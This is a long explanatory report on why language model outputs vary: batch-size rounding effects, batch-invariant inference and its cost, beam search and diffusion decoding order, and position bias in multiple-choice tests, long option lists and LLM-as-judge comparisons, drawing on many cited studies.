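A server processes requests from many users in batches. When a batch is large, each core of the graphics chip can compute a whole sum by itself. When a batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the program often splits each sum across several cores and then combines the results. For example, a sum of 100 numbers might become five sums of 20. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so their traffic changes the order of addition, even though nothing they write is part of the sum.

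A server would return exactly the same text if it received exactly the same batch of requests again, but a user can't arrange that. People often attribute different answers to the chip's cores finishing in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines, an AI company, tested this by running the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, and every result was identical to the last bit.

How the server processes a single conversation can also affect the answer. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detent* that a model groups its sums differently when it reads 100 tokens and then writes 50 than when it reads all 150 at once. Reusing stored computations from an earlier turn can change the grouping too.

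### From one token to a different text

In September 2025, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero. Each answer ran to 1,000 tokens. The company got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

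Such changes are rare at any single step. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared the output of five models in batches of various sizes with a fixed reference, counting only the steps before the two texts first differed. On two sets of maths problems and one of programming tasks, between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens changed. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B on the harder maths set was 0.48%. If every step had that chance of a change, the first change would come after about 200 tokens on average.

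In four of the five models, the replacement was always one of the three highest-scoring tokens. In the fifth, a small reasoning model, about one in ten replacements came from outside the top 50, so near ties explain only most of the changes.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found that increasing the batch size from 1 to 32 changed 62 of 32,640 tokens in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. All 62 changes occurred among the 4.3% of steps where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart.

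They also found that batch size made no difference to the gap between the top two scores with texts of 512 tokens, but with texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 changed that gap at more than half of the steps. Someone who happened to test only at 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that the model was deterministic.

Once a single token differs, the model is continuing a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under load, with 512 tokens per answer. The two answers to a request usually matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but after that most pairs differed again almost immediately.

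### When the answer changes as well

When a model's wording changes, its final answer often stays the same. Xin and colleagues gave two models the 1,319 school-level maths problems in a standard test at three levels of server load, with greedy decoding. Load alone changed the text on 790 problems for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but the final answer on only 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 484 and 16. Some answers became right and others wrong, so neither model's overall accuracy moved by more than about 0.3 percentage points.

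Harder problems need longer chains of reasoning, so an early change has more chance to affect the answer. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on every combination of two types of graphics chip, two chip counts (two or four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 or 32), making 12 set-ups. With greedy decoding in bfloat16, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 competition problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups.

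That test has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three problems. On another test with 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points, even though the model's text diverged on more than 90% of the problems. In 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, the text diverged on 2.2% of the 500 problems, and accuracy on AIME did not vary.

Commercial services vary too, though not always for this reason. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by sending 70 prompts five times a day on two days, requesting temperature zero wherever the service accepted it. Only three combinations of model and service returned identical text for every prompt within a day: two Gemini models through Google's Gemini API, and Claude Haiku 4.5 through Amazon Bedrock. Some of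 the variation elsewhere may be ordinary sampling, because users can't always turn sampling off. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, tells developers that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting.

### Fixing the order of addition

Batch-invariant computation adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the size of the batch. In attention, the part of a language model that combines information from earlier tokens, an ordinary program divides those tokens into a number of groups that depends on the load. It might divide 1,000 tokens into four groups of 250 under one load and two groups of 500 under another. Thinking Machines wrote a batch-invariant version that fixes the group size instead, so 1,000 tokens always form three groups of 256 and one of 232. With this and similar changes elsewhere in the model, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

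This makes the program slower, because it can no longer adapt its sums to the load. In a separate test, the company's server took 42 seconds instead of 26 to answer 1,000 requests. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that a faster version still slowed SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, by an average of 34%.

Making one request's output reproducible slows the whole batch. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second for a batch of 11 ordinary requests, and 415 when one of the 11 needed reproducible output. On larger models spread over four chips, Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of SGLang and its rival vLLM took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. The highest figure came from an overloaded server whose queue kept growing.

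Researchers found several cheaper methods in 2026:

- Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast routines already add in a fixed order, and that the trouble comes from switching between routines as the batch changes. Fixing the choice of routine in advance brought the time per token down to between 1.04 and 1.17 times normal.
- *BlockLock* (2026) describes a method that fixes the shape of the batch, and reports an overhead of 5.4% to 6.9%.
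- Chu and colleagues recomputed only the steps where the top two scores were close. For Llama-3.1-8B, rechecking 18.56% of steps made every test sequence reproducible.
- Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained a small model to leave wider gaps between its top two scores. The share of texts that diverged fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, at a cost of 1.3 to 2.9 points of accuracy.

Adoption is still partial. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* describes a beta feature that users have to switch on. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports batch-invariant routines throughout training and everyday use, with minimal overhead.

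Developers also want consistent arithmetic for reinforcement learning, where they often generate a model's answers with one program and train on them with another. If the two programs compute slightly different probabilities, training can fail. When Xin and colleagues trained a small model in the usual way, its average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 within about 200 steps. With identical arithmetic in both programs, the reward rose to 0.843.

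None of these methods makes a model's output the same everywhere. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical results only when the type of chip, the software, the number format and the way the model is split among chips all stay the same. A company that moves its model to new hardware may therefore get different answers to the same prompts.

### Beam search

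Rounding matters because greedy decoding picks one token at a time and never revisits a choice. Beam search, long the standard method in machine translation, reduces the risk of a bad early choice by keeping a fixed number of partial texts at each step, but it can still discard the start of the best text.

Suppose a model writes a two-word sentence. The table shows the three possible first words and the most probable second word after each. No other second word has a probability above 0.3.

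| First word | Probability | Best second word | Probability after the first | Whole sentence |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Dogs | 0.40 | bark | 0.40 | 0.160 |
| Cats | 0.35 | sleep | 0.40 | 0.140 |
| Birds | 0.25 | sing | 0.90 | 0.225 |

A beam search of width two proceeds as follows:

1. It ranks the first words, keeps "Dogs" and "Cats", and discards "Birds".
2. It extends the two that remain. The best results are "Dogs bark" at 0.160 and "Cats sleep" at 0.140.
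3. It returns "Dogs bark".

"Birds sing" is the most probable sentence, but the search never reaches it. A beam of width three would have found it.

A tie at the cutoff can make the program return a less probable answer. If "Cats" and "Birds" both had a probability of 0.30, the program could keep only one of them. It would return "Birds sing", now at 0.270, if its code kept "Birds", but "Dogs bark", at 0.160, if it kept "Cats".

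Widening the beam brings the search closer to the most probable text, but early translation systems showed that this text may be a bad one. Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles reported in 2017 that translations improved as the beam widened, then got worse beyond a certain width. In 2019, Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne used an exact search and found that the model's most probable translation was empty for more than half of their test sentences. Every extra word multiplies the probability of a text by a number below one, which favours short texts. This fault had been hidden because narrow beams failed to find those short texts.

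### Which blank to fill first

Greedy decoding and ordinary beam search generate text from left to right. A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and can fill them in any order.

Suppose such a model has to fill in a two-word city name, and gives Los Angeles a probability of 40%, New York 35% and New Delhi 25%. If the program fills the first blank first, it picks "New" (60%) over "Los" (40%), and then "York" over "Delhi". If it fills the second blank first, it picks "Angeles" (40%), and the first word has to be "Los". The order of filling changes the city, even though the program uses no random numbers and there are no ties. A common rule is to start with the blank where the model is most confident. Here that is the first blank, so the program would choose New York, although Los Angeles is more probable.

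*Improving Diffusion Language Model Decoding through Joint Search* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared three orders for filling in blanks, using two maths tests and two programming tests on two versions of LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. With one attempt per problem, filling the blank with the highest-confidence prediction first came first or second in seven of the eight combinations of model and test. Working from left to right did best on the maths tests but worst on one of the programming tests.

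The ranking changed when the program could try each problem many times with some randomness. With 256 attempts per problem on one maths test, it solved about 80% of the problems at least once when it filled the blanks in random or left-to-right order, but only about 40% when it first filled the blank it was most confident about. Shen and colleagues then adapted beam search to keep several partly filled texts that differed in both their words and filling order. This raised accuracy by 3.1 to 7.9 points over the most-confident-first rule, depending on the test.

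Diffusion language models are still much less common than models that generate text from left to right. vLLM announced native support for its first one, DiffusionGemma, in June 2026.

### Ties between reasoning steps and between answers

Some programs search over steps of reasoning instead of single tokens. They ask a language model for several possible next steps, have it rate each one, keep the best few and repeat. In Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method, Shunyu Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 rate partial solutions to an arithmetic puzzle as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and kept the five best at each step. With only three ratings, many steps tie. If a program sorts the steps by rating and keeps the first five, it may drop a step only because the model listed it late. If a program instead follows one line of reasoning at a time and stops at the first solution it accepts, its answer depends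 on the order in which it tries the steps, even if no ratings tie.

Another common method is to sample several complete answers and return the most frequent one. Suppose four samples arrive in the order 12, 15, 15, 12. Python's standard counting tool lists answers with equal counts in the order they first appeared, so a program that takes the top entry returns 12. If the program requests the samples in parallel and counts them as they arrive, the result may depend on which reply arrives first, even if the random seeds are fixed.

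Ties are common in small votes. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, four samples split evenly 37.5% of the time, and 40 samples split evenly 12.5% of the time. An odd number of samples prevents a tie between two answers, but with three possible answers, five samples can still produce a tie, with two votes each for two answers and one for the third.

### Reproducible but not predictable

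A system is reproducible if the same input always gives the same output. Predictability also requires that someone who knows what the system chose in one case can tell what it will choose in another that differs only in irrelevant ways. Batch-invariant computation provides only reproducibility. Swapping two CVs creates a different prompt, so the model computes new scores, which may differ from the old ones even if the arithmetic is perfect.

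The chooser in Yin and colleagues' toy example gives a bonus to the first position. It is fully deterministic, but reversing the list always reverses its choice.

Repeating a prompt is therefore a poor test of whether a model has a firm preference. At temperature zero, repetition on an ordinary server shows whether rounding can change the answer, while a batch-invariant server gives the same answer every time. A model with a strong enough bias towards the first position could choose Ashley over Emily in 100 out of 100 runs, then choose Emily every time once the CVs are swapped.

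## How much does option order change answers to questions with a correct answer?

Exam questions have an answer key, so testers can see when reordering the options turns a right answer into a wrong one. In 2023 this often happened even with the best models. Large models now score almost the same in any order on short English questions, but order affects some of them much more in other languages. Large models also still have trouble with lists of hundreds of options.

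In 2023, Pouya Pezeshkpour and Estevam Hruschka tested several models on five multiple-choice exams. They compared the score each model would get if the options in every question were in the best order for that model with the score it would get if they were in the worst. According to their Megagon Labs summary, *Order Matters*, GPT-4 had a gap of 13.1 percentage points even though its accuracy was above 90%, and the largest gap for any model was about 75 points. These gaps are larger than the spread in accuracy across fixed orders would be, because the worst order can differ from question to question. Chujie Zheng and colleagues also found large changes in scores that year when they put every correct answer in the same position.

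### Moving the correct answer on MMLU

Li and colleagues did the same in October 2026 with eight newer models and about 14,000 MMLU questions. The models either answered immediately or reasoned step by step first, with or without five solved examples in the prompt. The table gives the accuracy spread in percentage points.

| Model | At once | At once, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
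|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much steadier, but the trend is weak apart from the smallest model, which is clearly the worst. When the models answered immediately, Qwen3-235B had a larger spread than Qwen3-8B, which is about a thirtieth of its size.

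Step-by-step reasoning has a clearer effect. Without solved examples, it reduced the spread for six of the eight models. GPT-5.2's spread stayed at 3.6 points, or about 500 questions, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose slightly. Most models did best when the correct answer came first.

Li and colleagues also gave the models 1,425 questions in each of four other languages, again with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5.2's spread was 20.8 points in Chinese, compared with 4.1 in Spanish and 6.0 in both Arabic and Japanese. Qwen3-32B's spread was 2.6 points in Chinese but 29.5 in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4's spread never exceeded 3.4 points in any language. The two large spreads have no obvious explanation, and a developer could not have predicted them from the same model's results in English.

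### Flips that cancel out

A small accuracy spread can hide many changed answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two options each. It gets 80 right in both orders, picks whichever option comes first on another ten, and picks whichever comes second on the last ten. It scores 90% whether the correct answers come first or second, so its spread is zero even though 20 of its answers change with the order.

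Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, give an exact formula for this. They rotate the options so that each one appears once in every position, and count a question as flipped if the chosen option ever changes. The accuracy spread equals the flip rate times the spread on the flipped questions alone, so it can be much smaller than the flip rate but never larger. In the example, it is 20% times zero, which is zero.

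Ok and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters on 12 sets of questions. They took each model's most probable letter as its answer, with no reasoning beforehand. One question asked what type of energy a radiator gives off. Phi-3-mini, a small model, answered A in all four rotations of the options, so it was right only when "heat" was at A. In the other three, it gave "heat" between 32% and 44% of the probability, but the option at A got more.

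More accurate models flipped less often, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate. This is partly arithmetic, since a question that flips must have a wrong answer in at least one rotation. Near ties also played a part. In random pairs of one flipping question and one steady question, the model's top two options were typically closer together in the flipping question about 85% of the time.

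Flips can also change which model ranks higher. On tests with at least three options, 15.4% of model pairs swapped ranks in at least one rotation. Ok and colleagues reduced this to 10.6% by also asking each question with the options reversed and combining the probabilities. This method raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but some of the added consistency came from repeated mistakes, as the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points.

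Ok and colleagues also asked three recent OpenAI models 535 MMLU questions, with the answer options in four rotations. They asked the first rotation twice because commercial models can give different answers to the same prompt.

| Model | Answers changed on repeating | Answers changed on reordering |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

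Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answers clearly more often when the order changed than when the same question was repeated unchanged. Without the repeats, a tester would have blamed order for many changes that were probably random. The models had to reply with a single letter, so these figures don't measure how consistently the models answer when they write out their reasoning first.

### Does reasoning remove the effect?

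Many recent models can write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Li and colleagues call these models "almost immune" to position bias, but they tested only two, both made by DeepSeek. DeepSeek-V3.2 became steadier with its thinking mode switched on. DeepSeek-V4 had little room to improve because its spread was already 1.5 points with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Its accuracy fell slightly in thinking mode.

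*More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) reports that position bias grows with reasoning length. The study covered DeepSeek-R1, two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and two ordinary models prompted to reason step by step. In 12 of 13 set-ups, questions with longer reasoning showed more position bias, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.41.

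Length may not be the cause, because models tend to reason for longer on hard questions, where the options are also more likely to be nearly tied. To test this, the researchers cut off the reasoning at various points and had the model continue from there. The smaller Qwen-based model switched to an option in its favoured position 16% of the time after early cuts and 32% after late ones. This supports the idea that bias builds up during reasoning, but only long chains of reasoning can be cut late, so harder questions may still explain part of the difference.

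The full-size DeepSeek-R1 showed very little bias overall, scoring 0.019 on the study's scale, but it scored 0.071 on the quarter of questions with the longest reasoning. The study suggests that high accuracy hides the bias without removing its cause.

In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models on the Law School Admission Test. Ku shuffled the five options in 1,037 questions from ten past tests and compared the results with those from the original order.

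| Model | Original accuracy | Shuffled accuracy | Right only in original order | Right only when shuffled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 5 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 98.5% | 4 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.4% | 14 | 11 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 97.0% | 17 | 15 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 32 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 150 | 158 |
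| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 63.1% | 130 | 129 |

No model's accuracy changed by more than one point. QwQ-32B's accuracy did not change, but it went from right to wrong on 32 questions and from wrong to right on another 32. The smallest model changed on 308 questions, or 30% of the test.

Order didn't necessarily cause these changes. Ku also asked each model every question five times without shuffling. The smallest model gave the same answer all five times on only 35% of questions, compared with 93% for GPT-5, so the smallest model's 308 changes could be mostly random.

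A shuffle is also a weak test for position bias. If the correct answers are spread over all five positions before and after it, a model that favours A gains on some questions and loses on others, so its accuracy barely changes. Ku checked for this by counting how often each model chose each letter, and found no significant preference. Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, objects more generally that single shuffles mix position bias with random variation. Ceiling effects are a problem here too, because GPT-5 got so few questions wrong that there was little for order to change.

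Large reasoning models therefore rarely change their answers when the options are reordered on questions they can answer, but this may be mainly because the questions are easy for them. Whether reasoning helps also seems to depend on whether the question has a correct answer. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models resisted position effects much better on factual questions than on questions of human preference. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), step-by-step reasoning made position bias stronger in four small models choosing between options with no correct answer.

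### Worked examples in the prompt

Developers often put a few solved examples in a prompt to show the model what to do, and the order of those examples can also affect its answers. Yao Lu and colleagues reported in 2021 that, on some simple classification tasks, reordering the same examples could move a model's accuracy from near chance to close to the best results of the time.

Li and colleagues added examples but did not reorder them. When the models answered immediately, adding five examples raised the accuracy spread from 8.6 to 19.8 points for Qwen3-30B and from 1.6 to 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. The effect on DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.2 was small.

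One possible reason is that models copy the pattern of answers in the examples. If C is the correct answer in four of five examples, a model may lean towards C. *ABCD* (2026) tested this with nonsense questions, where the only cues are the options' positions, their labels and the examples. Different models relied on different cues, and some used all three. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had already found that adding examples did not reliably make models less sensitive to option order.

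### Long lists

A program that assigns medical codes or picks a software tool may have to choose among hundreds of options, far more than the four or five in most exam questions. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of 5 to 640 candidates, only one of them correct. On a medical diagnosis task, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98.5% with five candidates to 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640. Three smaller open-weight models scored between 0% and 9% with 640.

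Order is only part of the reason, since a longer list also contains more wrong answers that could mislead the model. But the open-weight models strongly favoured options near the start. In lists of 160 diagnoses, the correct ones were spread evenly, so about 20% of choices should have come from the first fifth. Llama-3.1-8B made 81% of its choices there, Phi-4-mini 69% and Qwen3-30B 46%. The models still favoured early options when Lin and colleagues numbered the candidates backwards, so they were not just choosing low numbers.

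Prompt length doesn't explain the decline either. Adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the diagnosis task by at most 8.5 points, and slightly raised its accuracy on a task that asked it to pick out a relevant passage.

To study how early candidates keep their advantage, Lin and colleagues then identified the wrong answer that Llama-3.1-8B rated highest in a list of 80 and inserted the correct answer at different points. The later the correct answer came, the more often the model stayed with the wrong one.

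Two changes to the procedure each raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by roughly 20 points with 160 candidates:

- The program splits the list into small groups, has the model choose a winner from each, and then compares the winners.
- The program shows the model the whole list in several random orders and combines the answers.

Both also weakened the bias towards earlier options. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy but did little to reduce this bias. Lin and colleagues measured the bias only in open-weight models, so it is unclear how much of GPT-5.4's decline comes from option order.

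### Documents in a long prompt

Many AI systems search a collection of documents and paste the results into the model's prompt. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models used information at the beginning or end of a long prompt better than information in the middle, an effect they called "lost in the middle". GPT-3.5's accuracy could drop by more than 20 points depending on where the information appeared.

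The effect is now much smaller at similar lengths. Li and colleagues gave their eight models 20 documents per question and moved the one containing the answer to five different places. In English, the spread in accuracy across positions ranged from 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 to 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B. Each test had 500 questions, so 2.1 points is about ten questions and could easily be chance. Most models still did slightly worse when the document was in the middle. Spreads were somewhat larger in Arabic, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4, though GPT-5.2's was only 1.2.

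Thinking mode also made the DeepSeek models steadier here. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking than without. In about two-thirds of them, the model without thinking had failed to reconcile conflicting documents or had missed the most relevant one.

Much longer prompts can still cause severe failures. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed maths and science questions at different points in a long text. With 64,000 tokens of filler that included worked solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash's accuracy fell by 88 points, to 8%, when the question moved from the end to the middle. The model has to identify which problem it is supposed to solve, so this task differs from finding a fact in one of 20 documents.

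A flatter accuracy curve can reflect worse performance. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) found that the "lost in the middle" effect disappeared once the text filled more than half of the maximum length a model accepts, mainly because accuracy at the beginning had fallen to the level of the middle or below it.

Sampling several answers and taking the most common one doesn't solve the problem. Byerly and Khashabi (2026) found that it made results worse on long texts. If the documents appear in the same order every time, the model can miss the same one in every sample, and the most common answer will repeat that mistake.

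### Tests the model has already seen

Factors other than option order can also distort multiple-choice scores, and some may matter more. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, gave models the options without the questions, and many still did much better than chance. This above-chance performance was strongly associated with contamination, meaning that test questions had appeared in the model's training data. The position of the options had a relatively minor effect.

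The finding explains why models can answer without seeing the question, but it doesn't measure how many answers would change if the options were reordered. Contamination can make a model look less sensitive to option order than it is, because a model that has memorised the text of the correct answer can pick it wherever it appears. If the model has memorised only the letter, it will fail when the correct answer moves to a different one.

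The ten LSATs in Ku's large comparison were old enough to have been in the models' training data. Ku also used a test from April 2025, after the training data of all eight models ended. This test had only 77 questions. Shuffling its options changed the scores of the six larger models by at most two questions.

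## Does order only break ties, or can it override a preference?

Unlike exam questions, comparisons between essays, summaries or job candidates usually have no answer key. If a model picks a different essay when their order is swapped, it may have rated the two equally and used order only to break the tie, which does little harm. But it may also have rated one essay higher and passed it over because of its place in the list.

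Order can override a preference as well as break ties. Judge models change their verdicts most often after reordering when the options are close in quality, but order can also make a model pick the option it would otherwise favour less, sometimes one that is clearly worse.

### How often judge models change their verdict

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had 13 judge models compare every pair of answers in both orders. The judges could declare a tie. A pair counted as inconsistent if the two verdicts differed, including when only one was a tie.

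The six answers in the easy set came from models of very different ability, ranging from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to a Llama model with one billion parameters. All six answers in the hard set came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows the share of inconsistent pairs for seven of the judges.

| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 26.9% |
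| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |

The abstract puts both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 at nearly a quarter of difficult cases, which fits only Gemini.

Some verdicts would have changed even if Feng and colleagues had repeated the question in the same order, because the judges ran at their default temperatures. They can't rule out chance by showing that the overall rate stayed almost the same when they ran the whole test ten times with two judges, because random changes in individual verdicts average out over thousands of them.

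However, chance can make a judge that ignores order contradict itself at most two-thirds of the time on average, which happens when it picks among the three verdicts at random. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that Feng and colleagues tested separately, contradicted itself on 81.5% of hard pairs, so order must have influenced its verdicts. The 13 main judges all stayed below two-thirds, so their contradictions could come from any mixture of chance and order.

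Feng and colleagues also tested 20 graduate-level annotators, who were inconsistent on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. But a different person judged each order, so these figures include ordinary disagreement between people and are weak evidence of how much order affects any one person.

### Judges lean in different directions

*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a narrower question. The researchers took 258 chatbot answers and inserted an advertisement at one of four places in each, with or without a "Sponsored" label. The two versions in each pair shared an answer and an advertised product but differed in the advertisement's position and slightly in its wording. Eight judges answered six questions about each pair, seeing it in both orders. On average, 31.4% of their verdicts changed when the order was reversed.

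The table covers the last question, which asked which version the judge preferred overall. The two right-hand columns leave out ties.

| Judge | Changed, ad labelled | Changed, ad unlabelled | Chose first version, labelled | Chose first version, unlabelled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 13.1% | 23.3% | 49.4% | 49.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 14.6% | 22.9% | 47.2% | 48.3% |
| Grok 4.1 | 18.3% | 26.2% | 47.3% | 43.7% |
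| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.1% | 27.4% | 41.6% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.1% | 32.8% | 37.2% | 35.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.9% | 43.5% | 54.1% | 58.9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 33.0% | 42.4% | 38.6% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.6% | 44.8% | 35.7% | 36.9% |

Llama 4 Maverick tended to choose the first version, while most of the other models tended to choose the second. Human annotators chose the first version about 51% of the time.

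Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the first of two unlabelled versions 35.3% of the time. With that imbalance, swapping the order must change at least 29% of its verdicts. The measured figure was 32.8%, so nearly all the changes came from a steady lean towards the second version. GPT-5.4 had no detectable lean on this question, but swapping the order still changed 23.3% of its verdicts. Those changes went in both directions and cancelled out, so its lean could have varied from pair to pair, or many of the changes could have been random.

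Judges that lean the same way can also differ widely in how strongly they lean. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had three inexpensive models compare news summaries in both orders at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first in both orders once. The counts were 273 and 27 for GPT-4o-mini, and 68 and 38 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

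### The same model at both ends of the ranking

GPT-5.4 was one of the steadiest judges of advertisements, but it was the least steady judge in a benchmark that LechMazur (2026) announced on X in April. The judges compared two lightly edited versions of the same story and could decline to choose. When the order was swapped, the median judge reversed its choice in 45% of the pairs where it gave decisive verdicts, and GPT-5.4, at its high setting, did so in 66%. On a story called "midnight bakery", for example, it picked whichever version came first.

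On average, the judges chose the first story 63% of the time and gave it an extra 0.26 points on a seven-point scale. Mistral Large 3 was the outlier, favouring the second story as it had favoured the second version of the advertisements. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate, 20%, but it gave usable verdicts on only 55% of pairs, so it may look steady because it didn't answer the difficult ones.

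The two tests differ in several ways that could explain GPT-5.4's results. Most of the judges in the advertising test strongly favoured advertisements at the end of the answer, and a judge that applies a simple rule like this will give the same verdict whichever version it sees first. A judge comparing two light edits of one story has no such rule to apply. LechMazur also counted only decisive verdicts, while Ai and colleagues counted ties and told the judges not to reason step by step. A flip rate therefore describes a model on a particular task, and a developer can't assume it holds for another. None of these tests of judges includes a GPT-6 model.

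### Order inside a scoring guide

The order of options can affect a judge's score even when it sees only one text. Many developers give the judge a rubric, a list that describes what each score from 1 to 5 means, and ask it to choose a score. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) rearranged these descriptions so that every score appeared equally often in each position. An unbiased judge would then choose each position 20% of the time.

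On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the description in last place 31.4% of the time and the one in first place 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose first place more often, at 27.8% compared with 16.8% for last. GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

When a prompt asked for separate scores on qualities such as coherence and fluency, moving a criterion up or down the list also changed its average score. On the five-point scale, the average gap between a criterion's scores in its highest- and lowest-scoring positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points, depending on the judge and dataset. The largest single gap was 0.80 points.

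Xu and colleagues then ranked four answers to each prompt, once with the usual 1-to-5 order and once with scores averaged over ten orders. The top answer changed on between 15% and 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Some of these changes are probably broken ties. At temperature zero and with one fixed order, each answer gets a whole-number score, so two answers will often share first place. Averaging over ten orders produces fractional scores, which separate them. The figures therefore don't measure how often order overrode a judge's preference.

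### Reversals are most common between close options

All 13 of Feng and colleagues' main judges were less consistent on the hard set than on the easy one, and most had at least two and a half times as many inconsistent pairs. Scores from a separate model confirmed that the hard answers were closer in quality, and people took an average of 10.4 minutes to compare a hard pair and 7.3 minutes to compare an easy one. Lin Shi and colleagues had earlier reached a similar conclusion. According to Xu and colleagues' summary of that work, the gap in quality between two answers has a significant effect on position bias, but a difference in length does not.

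The advertising test shows the same thing without changing the texts. When GPT-5.4 was asked which version read more naturally, with the advertisements labelled, it changed 12.7% of its verdicts after their order was swapped. When it was asked which advertisement it would be more likely to click, it changed 51.6%. The text gives a language model some basis for judging naturalness but little for predicting its own clicks. Across all eight judges, the click question produced the most changes and the question about which advertisement was easier to notice produced the fewest.

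The judges rarely chose "Tie", even though their instructions told them to do so when a difference was minor or unclear. GPT-5.4 chose it on fewer than 1% of pairs when asked for its overall preference. The models that readily declared ties between job applications had an easier task, because those applications were identical.

This pattern fits both the idea that order only breaks ties and the idea that it overrides small preferences, since a bonus for position would outweigh a small difference in merit more often than a large one. Telling the two apart requires finding out what a model would choose if order had no influence.

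### Robust preference, fragile preference and indifference

As a test, Yin and colleagues propose showing the model options a and b equally often in each order and counting how often it chooses each, first at temperature zero and then at temperature one.

| What the model does | Share choosing a at temperature 0 | Share choosing a at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustly prefers a | about 100% | above 50% |
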